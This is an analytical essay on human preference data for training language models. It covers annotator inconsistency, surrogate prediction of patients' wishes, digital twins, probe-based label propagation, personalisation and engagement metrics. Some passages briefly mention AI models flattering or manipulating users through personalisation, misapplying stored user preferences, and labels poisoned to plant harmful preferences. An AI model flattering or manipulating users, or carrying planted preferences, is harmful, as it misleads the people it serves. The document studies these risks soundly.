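Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies from different models. They compared 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by the same person to similar material. In 136 pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But in 70 of those pairs the replies weren't identical, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently.

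The strictest test left 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same message. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as misreading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

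The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases, not 57% of all PRISM ratings. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the material. They considered greetings too trivial for that, so inconsistent ratings of greetings counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. But a person's score for a greeting could have changed because they were comparing it with a better or worse reply.

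The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

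People in both studies were reporting their own judgments, so asking for self-labels doesn't prevent this kind of inconsistency. The problem is probably worse when the question is far from someone's own experience. Most people have never had to judge the danger of an instruction about boron levels in a reactor, but the student has direct experience of her morning class. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one reply is clearly better than another.

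### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms would change the results. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that person's ratings

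A low value means someone gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Annotators below the median rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than annotators above it did. Removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Despite its name, this measure depends on how much a person's ratings vary across related prompts, not on whether they give the same answer twice. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from teasing a cat to torturing it. One annotator rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and another rates them all 90. The first annotator's ratings have a variance of 800 and the second's have a variance of zero, so the first will usually look less consistent, even though she may be paying closer attention to what each prompt asks for.

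The measure may also overstate the consistency of people who give high ratings. Ratings that average 90 out of 100 can't vary as much as ratings that average 50, because there is little room above 90. Someone who considers nearly every prompt in a theme very harmful will therefore tend to look consistent. Dividing by the person's usual variance may correct for some of this, but probably not all if their ratings are high in one theme and lower elsewhere.

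The 18.6% figure is good evidence that the verdicts depend on which annotators a project keeps, but it doesn't show that the discarded labels were worse. It would help to know how many verdicts change when the same number of annotators are removed at random. In a related simulation with groups of five, using only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

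A project would also struggle to avoid hiring inconsistent annotators, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in this measure. It would have to collect some labels from each annotator before deciding how much weight to give their labels.

### When a person's word is a decision

If the student says "I'm going to tomorrow's class", she may be making a decision, not predicting her behaviour from the mornings when she turned off her alarm. Some philosophers think such decisions are central to self-knowledge. They argue that believing and intending are things people do, and that declaring an attitude can commit someone to it. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (Gertler, 2018) discusses this view but defends a rival one, that self-knowledge rests on evidence.

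A self-label can therefore deserve weight for reasons other than accuracy. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgment can play:

| Role | What the judgment contributes | When designers may reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It applies the designers' own views to cases they have no time to judge | Whenever they disagree |
| Evidence | It helps them learn a fact, or what a community thinks | When other evidence is stronger |
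| Authority | It helps decide what the system should do | Not merely because they disagree |

Coyne classes Ouyang and colleagues' project as mainly extension, partly because the researchers preferred to hire annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Under extension, an annotator who misunderstands the researchers is wrong. If the project instead treated annotators as authorities, rejecting them for disagreeing would defeat the purpose of asking them.

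Coyne thinks annotators gain authority as a random or representative group of the public, and that the company must usually agree to be bound by their decision. Being hired by a company isn't enough to give a lone annotator authority. He recommends letting such a group decide some political questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election or refuse to answer. On style, he gives more weight to the company's preferences, since the chatbot is its product.

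A single user's authority over her own conversation therefore needs another justification, most obviously that the choice mainly affects her. If she asks for short answers, the chatbot should usually give them, even if it predicts that she would enjoy longer ones. It doesn't matter much if she had no preference until the chatbot asked, because she can decide on the spot. But she must have made the choice herself, so a worker who defends a switched reply hasn't thereby chosen it.

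Her decision also doesn't make her predictions or factual claims true. She can decide to attend tomorrow's class and still sleep through it. Preferring an answer that recommends a dose of medicine doesn't make the dose safe, and saying she isn't annoyed doesn't stop her from being annoyed. If an engineer wants to learn whether she will attend, whether the dose is safe, or whether she is annoyed, what she says is evidence, but better evidence can outweigh it.

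Her authority doesn't extend to other people's conversations either. She may choose a flattering reply for herself, but a company that trains a model on her choice may make it flatter everyone. Before training on her label, the company needs evidence that other users want the same thing, or a fair way for them to share in the decision.

Whether a project should remove inconsistent annotators also depends on why it asked them. If it wants evidence about how harmful a prompt is, giving less weight to people who contradict themselves may improve the result. But if the annotators represent the public, removing them is more like taking away people's votes because they changed their minds. In PluriHarms, the filter would also have removed the people who tended to see less harm, so the remaining group would no longer have represented the original range of opinion.

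## Predicting one person from a little of their own data

When a patient is unconscious, most American states direct doctors to ask a relative, whose job is to make the choice the patient would have made. Relatives know the patient far better than a paid annotator could, so their accuracy in predicting that choice is a useful benchmark for a model that has only a little of someone's own data.

### How often relatives guess right

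*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin.

Even this figure may overstate surrogates' accuracy. A stroke study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about four choices involving a clot-dissolving drug. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often someone would be right by always giving the patients' most common answer.

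| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or an adaptive randomised trial | 49% | 58% |

Surrogates did worse than the fixed answer every time, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.18. The comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogates, because the most common answer was identified from the patients' own answers. But a survey of other patients would usually identify the same one.

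*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule of this kind, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule ignores everything else about her, including her age and religion. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, since surrogates scored ten percentage points higher on them than in the full review. Many scenarios described the chance of recovery only in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat those words.

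*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted the person's answer better than their partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The models learned from labels people gave about themselves, but mostly from people other than the one whose answer was being predicted.

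Talking to the patient beforehand doesn't reliably help surrogates. The 2006 review found no improvement from earlier discussions, and *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which discussions only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies suggesting that discussion can help. In one, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Perhaps ordinary family conversations don't cover the things that decide these cases.

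Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients made unpredictable changes to their end-of-life preferences. Even perfect records of what patients wanted last year would therefore mispredict some of their choices today. The same article claims that surrogates do no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% figure if chance means a coin toss, though it fits the stroke study's kappas.

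Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor (a "P4") that uses the patient's own data instead of relying on demographics. It might, for example, be a language model trained on her emails and posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the objection in its title. A P4 would be unnecessary if a patient had written that she never wanted a ventilator, because her doctor could simply read it, and unhelpful if she had written only about football, because the model would have little relevant evidence. The harder case is a patient who left hundreds of scattered remarks about independence, faith and hospitals. A model could read all of them and a relative probably wouldn't, but somebody would have to test whether the remarks predict her choices.

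### Short descriptions of a person

Developers often give a language model a persona (a short description of someone, such as their age, country and education) and ask which of two answers that person would prefer. Dong, Hu and Collier tested this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). The models' judgments agreed poorly and inconsistently with people's own answers, and the researchers attributed much of this to personas too simple to predict much.

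Human outsiders did about as well as the model on the same task. This suggests that the main problem was missing information, which a more capable model can't supply.

The results improved when the model could rate its certainty. On two-way choices where it rated its certainty as high, it agreed with the person more than 80% of the time and did better than the human outsiders. But the ratings added no information to the persona. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time overall might be 82% accurate on the 30% of questions where its certainty is high, and about 58% accurate on the rest. The ratings are useful mainly because the developer can use them to choose which questions to put to the user.

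### Interviews and surveys

A two-hour interview gives a model much more information about a person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, also from 2024, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives. They gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

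The researchers scored the model against each person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share of answers the person repeated

The model matched about 69% of people's answers, and people repeated about 81% of their own, a ratio of 0.85. A model given only a demographic description had a ratio of 0.71, so the interview added about 11 correct answers per hundred questions.

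Dividing by self-consistency is fairer than expecting a perfect match, but a score of 1 isn't the highest possible. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of their answers will match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that always says "yes" will match 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. The 0.85 score therefore leaves more room for improvement than it seems to.

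Later tests of such "digital twins" were less encouraging. In 2025, Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in people's answers. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model given no information about the individual.

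Both results can be true. If nine people in ten give the same answer, a model can match most of them without any personal data, as with the stroke patients, nearly all of whom wanted the drug. A correlation measures only how well the predictions track differences between people. To find out whether personal data helps, an engineer should therefore compare the model with one that has no personal data, instead of looking only at its accuracy.

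A person's own answers are most useful when they are closely related to what is being predicted. On echo, five of a user's answers about their feelings helped predict a sixth better than outsiders' labels did. But a few answers may not be enough, even when they are closely related. *DT-PBO* (2025) used a survey in which each respondent made 18 choices between health-screening options that differed in cost, accuracy and other features. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on 16 of the choices and tested it on the other two. Both types of model they tried predicted the held-out choices poorly.

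Each of these models had to estimate how much one person cared about ten features, using only that person's 16 answers. One person's model inferred that she preferred tests that catch at least 85% of cases, especially for mammograms, and liked getting her invitation by telephone. Each of these patterns could be a real preference or an accident of the few options she saw. A model that started with estimates of how most people weigh cost against accuracy would have much less to learn from her answers.

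### Letting the model ask the questions

A model can also choose which information to collect. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas, 2023), a model asked a person questions and used each answer to decide what to ask next. In different versions of the method, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. It then predicted the person's decisions on new cases, and the researchers compared these predictions with the person's own decisions.

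The tasks included predicting which articles someone would want to read and when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model's questions often led to better predictions than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. People also found answering the questions less work, and said the questions raised things they hadn't thought of.

That last result is partly a reason for caution, because people may have formed some of these preferences only when asked. Someone who had never considered whether the thief's children were hungry could form a view while answering and apply it to the test cases a few minutes later, which would make the predictions look good. This matters most if the system stores her answer and uses it for a year.

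A successor, *STaR-GATE*, trains a model to ask better questions. Andukuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that the trained model's final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. In the test, another language model played the user from a written persona, so the result shows that the questions brought out facts in the persona. Real users may not know the answers or may get tired of being asked.

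### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

Standard training on preference data takes far more labels than any interview could collect. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, propose a way to stretch a small number. It relies on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. The method works as follows:

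1. Collect up to 500 pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one.
2. Run each prompt and reply through the language model and record the activations for the reply's last token, a word or part of one. The researchers used three layers just past the middle of the model.
3. Train a linear probe, a very simple model that turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1. It learns to give preferred replies high scores and rejected replies low ones.
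4. Use the probe to score up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and mark the higher-scoring reply in each as the better one.
5. Train the language model on these new labels in the usual way.

The score is σ(W·h + b), where h is the list of activations, W holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The activations already reflect qualities such as politeness and detail, so the probe only has to learn which of them the labeller likes. Similarly, Microsoft used searchers' feedback to choose a labelling prompt, not to teach a model about web pages.

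The probe's labels are often wrong. This table compares them with the labels from a 14-billion-parameter language model that simply received a scoring guide and chose between the replies:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58–62% correct | 47% |
| UltraFeedback | 60–63% correct | 71% |
| Nectar | 75–80% correct | 90% |

Asking a large model therefore worked better on two of the three datasets. The probe was more useful on HH-RLHF, where no model that Galatolo and Beloucif asked directly did much better than chance. They point out that human annotators agree only about 63% of the time on that dataset, and treat this as an upper limit on accuracy that the probe has nearly reached. But when two annotators make random errors around the same underlying answer, they agree with each other less often than either agrees with that answer. If their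 errors are independent, 63% agreement means that each gives the underlying answer about 75% of the time, so the probe could still improve a lot.

The fairest test gave both methods the same 500 labels from HH-RLHF. One copy of a language model trained directly on them, while another trained on the 50,000 labels that the probe had produced from them. An AI judge then compared their replies to 500 prompts, sometimes calling a tie:

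| Language model | Probe's labels won | Original 500 won | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | 18.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | 11.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 points |

The probe's labels did better with four of the five models, but only the leads for Qwen 14B and Llama 3B are clearly too large to be chance. Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the direct method more real labels. It usually overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, although with Gemma it was already slightly ahead at 1,000. Stretching 500 labels with the probe therefore helped about as much as collecting two to five times as many, which is a useful saving but much less than a hundredfold.

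The paper's most striking results suggest a larger saving. With a training method called IPO, models trained on the probe's labels sometimes beat models trained on 50,000 original ones. In a small human check of about 40 judgments, people also preferred the probe-trained model 76% of the time. But the wins over the original labels probably have more to do with how IPO behaved in these runs than with the quality of the probe's labels, because on UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost to models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. The results with DPO, a more common method, make more sense. In the AI judge's comparisons on HH-RLHF, the probe's labels beat random ones and lost to 50,000 original ones.

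None of these tests adapted a model to one person. The nearest was a test on PRISM that targeted a group, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. The probe was trained on 500 of the group's labels and then labelled about 27,000 pairs. In six of eight comparisons, the resulting model gave replies closer to those the group had preferred than a model trained on all the group's own labels did. A small language model scored how close the new replies were in wording and content, and nobody from the group judged them.

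The same method could work for an individual, but labeling 500 pairs at 30 seconds each would take just over four hours. Performance started to rise after about 100 labels and improved more slowly after 500, so a patient user might get some benefit from an hour or two of labeling.

### How an early error spreads

When the probe is 60% accurate, about 20,000 of its 50,000 labels are wrong. Random slips among the first 500 labels do limited damage, because the probe is fitted to all of them together. Consistent errors are more serious. If a user labels her 500 pairs during a busy week and keeps choosing the shorter reply, the probe will learn that she likes short replies and apply this to all 50,000 pairs, including requests for bedtime stories, where she may want longer ones. The new labels will then look like overwhelming evidence of a lasting preference, even if she preferred short replies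 only that week.

Discarding the probe's least confident labels barely helped, because its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Galatolo and Beloucif found no consistent pattern in its most confident errors on two of the datasets. On Nectar, errors were linked to differences in length between replies, and they suggest training the probe on replies of similar length to reduce this. Label smoothing, which treats each label as less certain during training, cut a small DPO model's loss rate against a model trained on the original labels from 63% to about 33%. It can't identify which labels are wrong.

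Galatolo and Beloucif also warn that someone could plant harmful preferences in the first few hundred labels, or that a community's most vocal members could supply all of them. They recommend checking those labels carefully before spreading them. For a single user, the obvious check is to have her label another 100 pairs some weeks later and compare her answers with the probe's. This would help show whether the busy week affected her original 500 labels, which can't be determined from those labels alone.

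### Personal preferences that outsiders score

Some researchers test personalisation without asking the person concerned. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that store a user's preferences and may apply them in the wrong place, for example by putting jokes in a letter to a court clerk. They made up ten users with five preferences each, such as a humorous tone or the nickname "Rambo", and had models write messages in 39 formal situations. This gave 1,950 cases in which a model should either apply a preference or leave it out.

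Three annotators, all authors on the paper, decided which preferences suited which messages, and Yoon and colleagues kept only the items on which all three agreed. This filter removed few items, because the annotators had agreed on 94.3% of the preferences. But the researchers had already dropped situations in which opinions were likely to differ, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner.

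| Model | Applied suitable preferences | Applied unsuitable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

Every model could list the stored preferences perfectly, so forgetting didn't cause their unsuitable uses. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these uses to 12.8% for Gemini and 21.5% for GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better.

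Outside annotators are reasonable judges of what a tax official will find inappropriate, because the official is an outsider too, but they know less about what the sender wants. *BenchPreS* counts emojis in a message to a financial adviser as a mistake, but someone who has known her adviser for twenty years may use them regularly. Requiring three annotators to agree makes the labels a more reliable record of shared manners. It also removes the cases where the user's own answer would add the most, as happened when Ouyang and colleagues' contractors skipped unclear prompts.

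### Personal or averaged preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on everyone's combined preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct and serves the other 40% badly. Someone in the minority on formality, length and tone gets a model that is wrong for her on all three. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on the LaMP benchmark.

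Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This depends on how accurately the model predicts each user's preference. Suppose 60 out of 100 users prefer direct answers, and the model guesses each user's preference correctly 70% of the time. Then 70 users get the style they want, compared with 60 when everyone got direct answers. But 18 of the 60 who prefer direct answers no longer get them. The model has to be more than 60% accurate to help on average, and almost perfect to leave nobody worse off.

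Relatives have done poorly compared with a simple population rule, which shows how hard this can be. The model could reduce the harm by keeping the common style unless it has strong evidence about a user, or by asking her. Gârbacea recommends that a system ask when it is unsure, and that users be able to see, correct and delete what it has learned about them.

Personalisation can also do harm when the predictions are right. A model that predicts which arguments will persuade a particular person can be used to manipulate her, and could slowly shift her preferences towards what its owner sells. It may reveal her politics or health from apparently harmless choices. If it always gives her what she liked before, she may have less reason to develop new tastes, and people who get their news through differently personalised models may have fewer shared facts to discuss. Averaging across people carries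 the opposite risk, that they become too alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which people who relied heavily on language models wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question.

As a compromise, Gârbacea proposes personalising style, tone and level of detail, taking more care with sensitive topics, and keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. The line between what to personalise and what to keep the same is harder to draw for emphasis than for emojis. For example, if a patient asks a chatbot for optimistic answers about her cancer treatment, it could follow her preference about tone by leaving out the survival rate, without saying anything false.

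## What deployed systems learned from clicks and user ratings

The company behind a chatbot can learn whether that patient likes optimistic answers from her behaviour, such as whether she keeps chatting. It can also pay someone to read the conversation and judge the answers, or ask the patient herself, usually with a thumbs-up button or a choice between two replies. Companies have trained systems on all three because behaviour is free and plentiful, paid judges follow instructions, and users know what they meant.

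### Viewing time as a sign of enjoyment

Social media companies have relied mostly on behaviour to infer what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host whose guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, in which case refilling it would make things worse.

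Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Suppose a woman opens a video app. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to her reflective self while she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each video, that her reflective self wants another.
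- p is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self, which plays the next one before her reflective self can object.

She wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Once she has had enough, she keeps watching until a video fails to hook her, which adds p/(1 − p) more. She gains v − W from each video she wanted and loses W on each extra one:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

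If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Type of video | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| More habit-forming | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Very habit-forming | 0.8 | 0.833 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The company sees her viewing rise from five videos to eight whether it makes the videos more interesting, which leaves her better off, or more habit-forming, which leaves her worse off. If it then makes them slightly more habit-forming than those in the last row, she quits, though each change until then will have looked like an improvement to the company.

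Viewing time can also mislead a company when no content is habit-forming. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than one short video that answers their question. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising viewing time comes close to maximising users' benefit if no content is very habit-forming and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model shows that a company can't tell from viewing time which situation it is in, but it doesn't show how often real apps harm their users. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the right ones. But someone who resolves to watch only documentaries may be wrong about what she'll enjoy, as the women who predicted how much they would enjoy their speed dates often were.

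### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with users' own judgments. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed.

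The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
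| Reader's view of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so Twitter had learned something from their behaviour about what they wanted. But they liked its political tweets slightly less than the political tweets they would have seen without it. If the ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a random political tweet from the algorithm above a random one from the newest tweets about 45% of the time.

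Twitter's internal experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a newest-first timeline did. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm satisfied the preferences people reveal through behaviour better than those they state, especially on politics. However, the extra time could have come partly from non-political tweets. To show that people lingered on political tweets they didn't want, researchers would need each user's behaviour and answers for the same tweets.

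The researchers also used the answers to try to build a better timeline. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this timeline were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in the algorithm's timeline, and readers felt happier.

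But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Reading this timeline instead of the algorithm's made no significant difference to readers' views of the two sides. Ranking by readers' stated preferences reduced the anger they saw, but may also have reduced their contact with people they disagreed with.

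The researchers avoided much of this problem with a small change. When two tweets had the same score, they ranked the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Users' answers still came first, and a judgment about what is good for public debate was used only to break ties.

This was an exploratory analysis with few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The timeline also used people's actual answers about each tweet, whereas a real platform would have to predict most answers from a few surveys. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users overall.

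### Paid judges of other people's prompts

Paid contractors gave language model companies more control over what their systems learned. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 model, contractors had to guess what customers intended, and at first they also marked answers as "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the answers. A page of insults, for example, could be used to hurt someone or to train a filter that detects insults.

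The labels also depended on the company's instructions. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor could therefore judge the same answer differently at the two stages without learning anything new about the user.

The main InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which was normal for such work. A second group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the main group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, a task that is easier to define, researchers agreed 73% of the time.

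Training on contractors' labels improved the model a great deal. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). An outsider can recognise an invented fact or an ignored instruction without knowing why the customer asked.

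Companies still rely on such paid workforces in 2026. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes how they buy the labels. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The company and its supplier spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and often throw away much of the early data. Companies have to keep buying labels because judgments of replies from their current family of models train the next version better than judgments of other models' replies.

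ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which is better, and the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures a user selects. Midjourney trains on these selections, but other companies may use theirs only to compare models. Users' comparisons can be noisy because the two replies are sometimes nearly the same, as Lambert found when ChatGPT asked him to choose.

Letting the person who writes a prompt judge the replies also avoids delays. In a long conversation, the user's next message depends on the reply she has just received, so if someone else had to choose that reply, she would have to wait for them before continuing.

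### Estimating which users pay attention

Nobody pays ordinary users to read both replies carefully, and a company can't require them to judge the same pair twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find careless users without repeating questions. The company generates one reply with a strong model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the strong model's reply more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time.

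Their model describes this with one equation:

chance of choosing the strong model's reply = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often fully attentive users choose the strong model's reply, and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 90% and η is 0.5, the user chooses the strong model's reply 70% of the time.

The company doesn't know anyone's attentiveness, or how common careless users are. Cai and Li estimate both with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. In a simplified version where users are either fully attentive or completely random, it works like this:

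1. Start with a guess, such as that half of all users are attentive.
2. Use the guess to estimate the chance that each user is attentive. With μ at 90%, someone who chose the strong model's reply in eight of ten comparisons has an 82% chance of being attentive. Someone who chose it in five of ten has a chance of less than 1%.
3. Average these chances over all users to get a better estimate of how many are attentive. If the average is 70%, the chance for the user with eight out of ten rises to 91%.
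4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The company then trains only on labels from users who are probably attentive. Cai and Li prove that, if the assumptions hold, the estimates approach the true values with enough users and comparisons.

The method assumes that the company knows μ. Clicks alone can't identify it, because fully attentive users who prefer the strong model 60% of the time produce the same data as users with an attentiveness of 0.2 who would prefer it every time if they were fully attentive. Cai and Li suggest finding μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples, so the method uses outside labels to decide which users' own labels to trust.

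The basic version also assumes that all attentive users prefer the strong model equally often. Suppose a user reads every reply closely but likes short answers, which the weaker model writes. She chooses the weaker model half the time, so the algorithm classifies her as careless and discards her labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, but she will still look careless if her taste is unusual within her group.

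The experiments couldn't test this, because they had no human users. A reward model stood in for a fully attentive person, and the simulated users followed its judgment some of the time and clicked at random otherwise. In one set of tests, 400 simulated users each made 50 comparisons. The researchers then trained a language model on the labels and measured how often its replies beat those of the same model before training:

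| Models that wrote the two replies | μ | All users' labels | Filtered labels | Filtered with true attentiveness known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality and did nothing when the same model wrote both replies. The results show that the method can find careless users if they behave exactly as the equation describes. Real users may read short replies and skim long ones, a possibility Cai and Li leave for future work. The method also requires giving users some replies from a model that the company knows is worse.

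### What users' votes reward

An attentive user can still cast a vote that makes a bad training label. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such votes in seven preference datasets, without deciding in advance which qualities of a reply might matter. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's list from the other's.
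2. Train a small neural network to describe each difference with a few of 32 possible features, about four per pair on average.
3. Have a language model read pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

These features captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about people's choices. Some of the effects were large:

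| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual content | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
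| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

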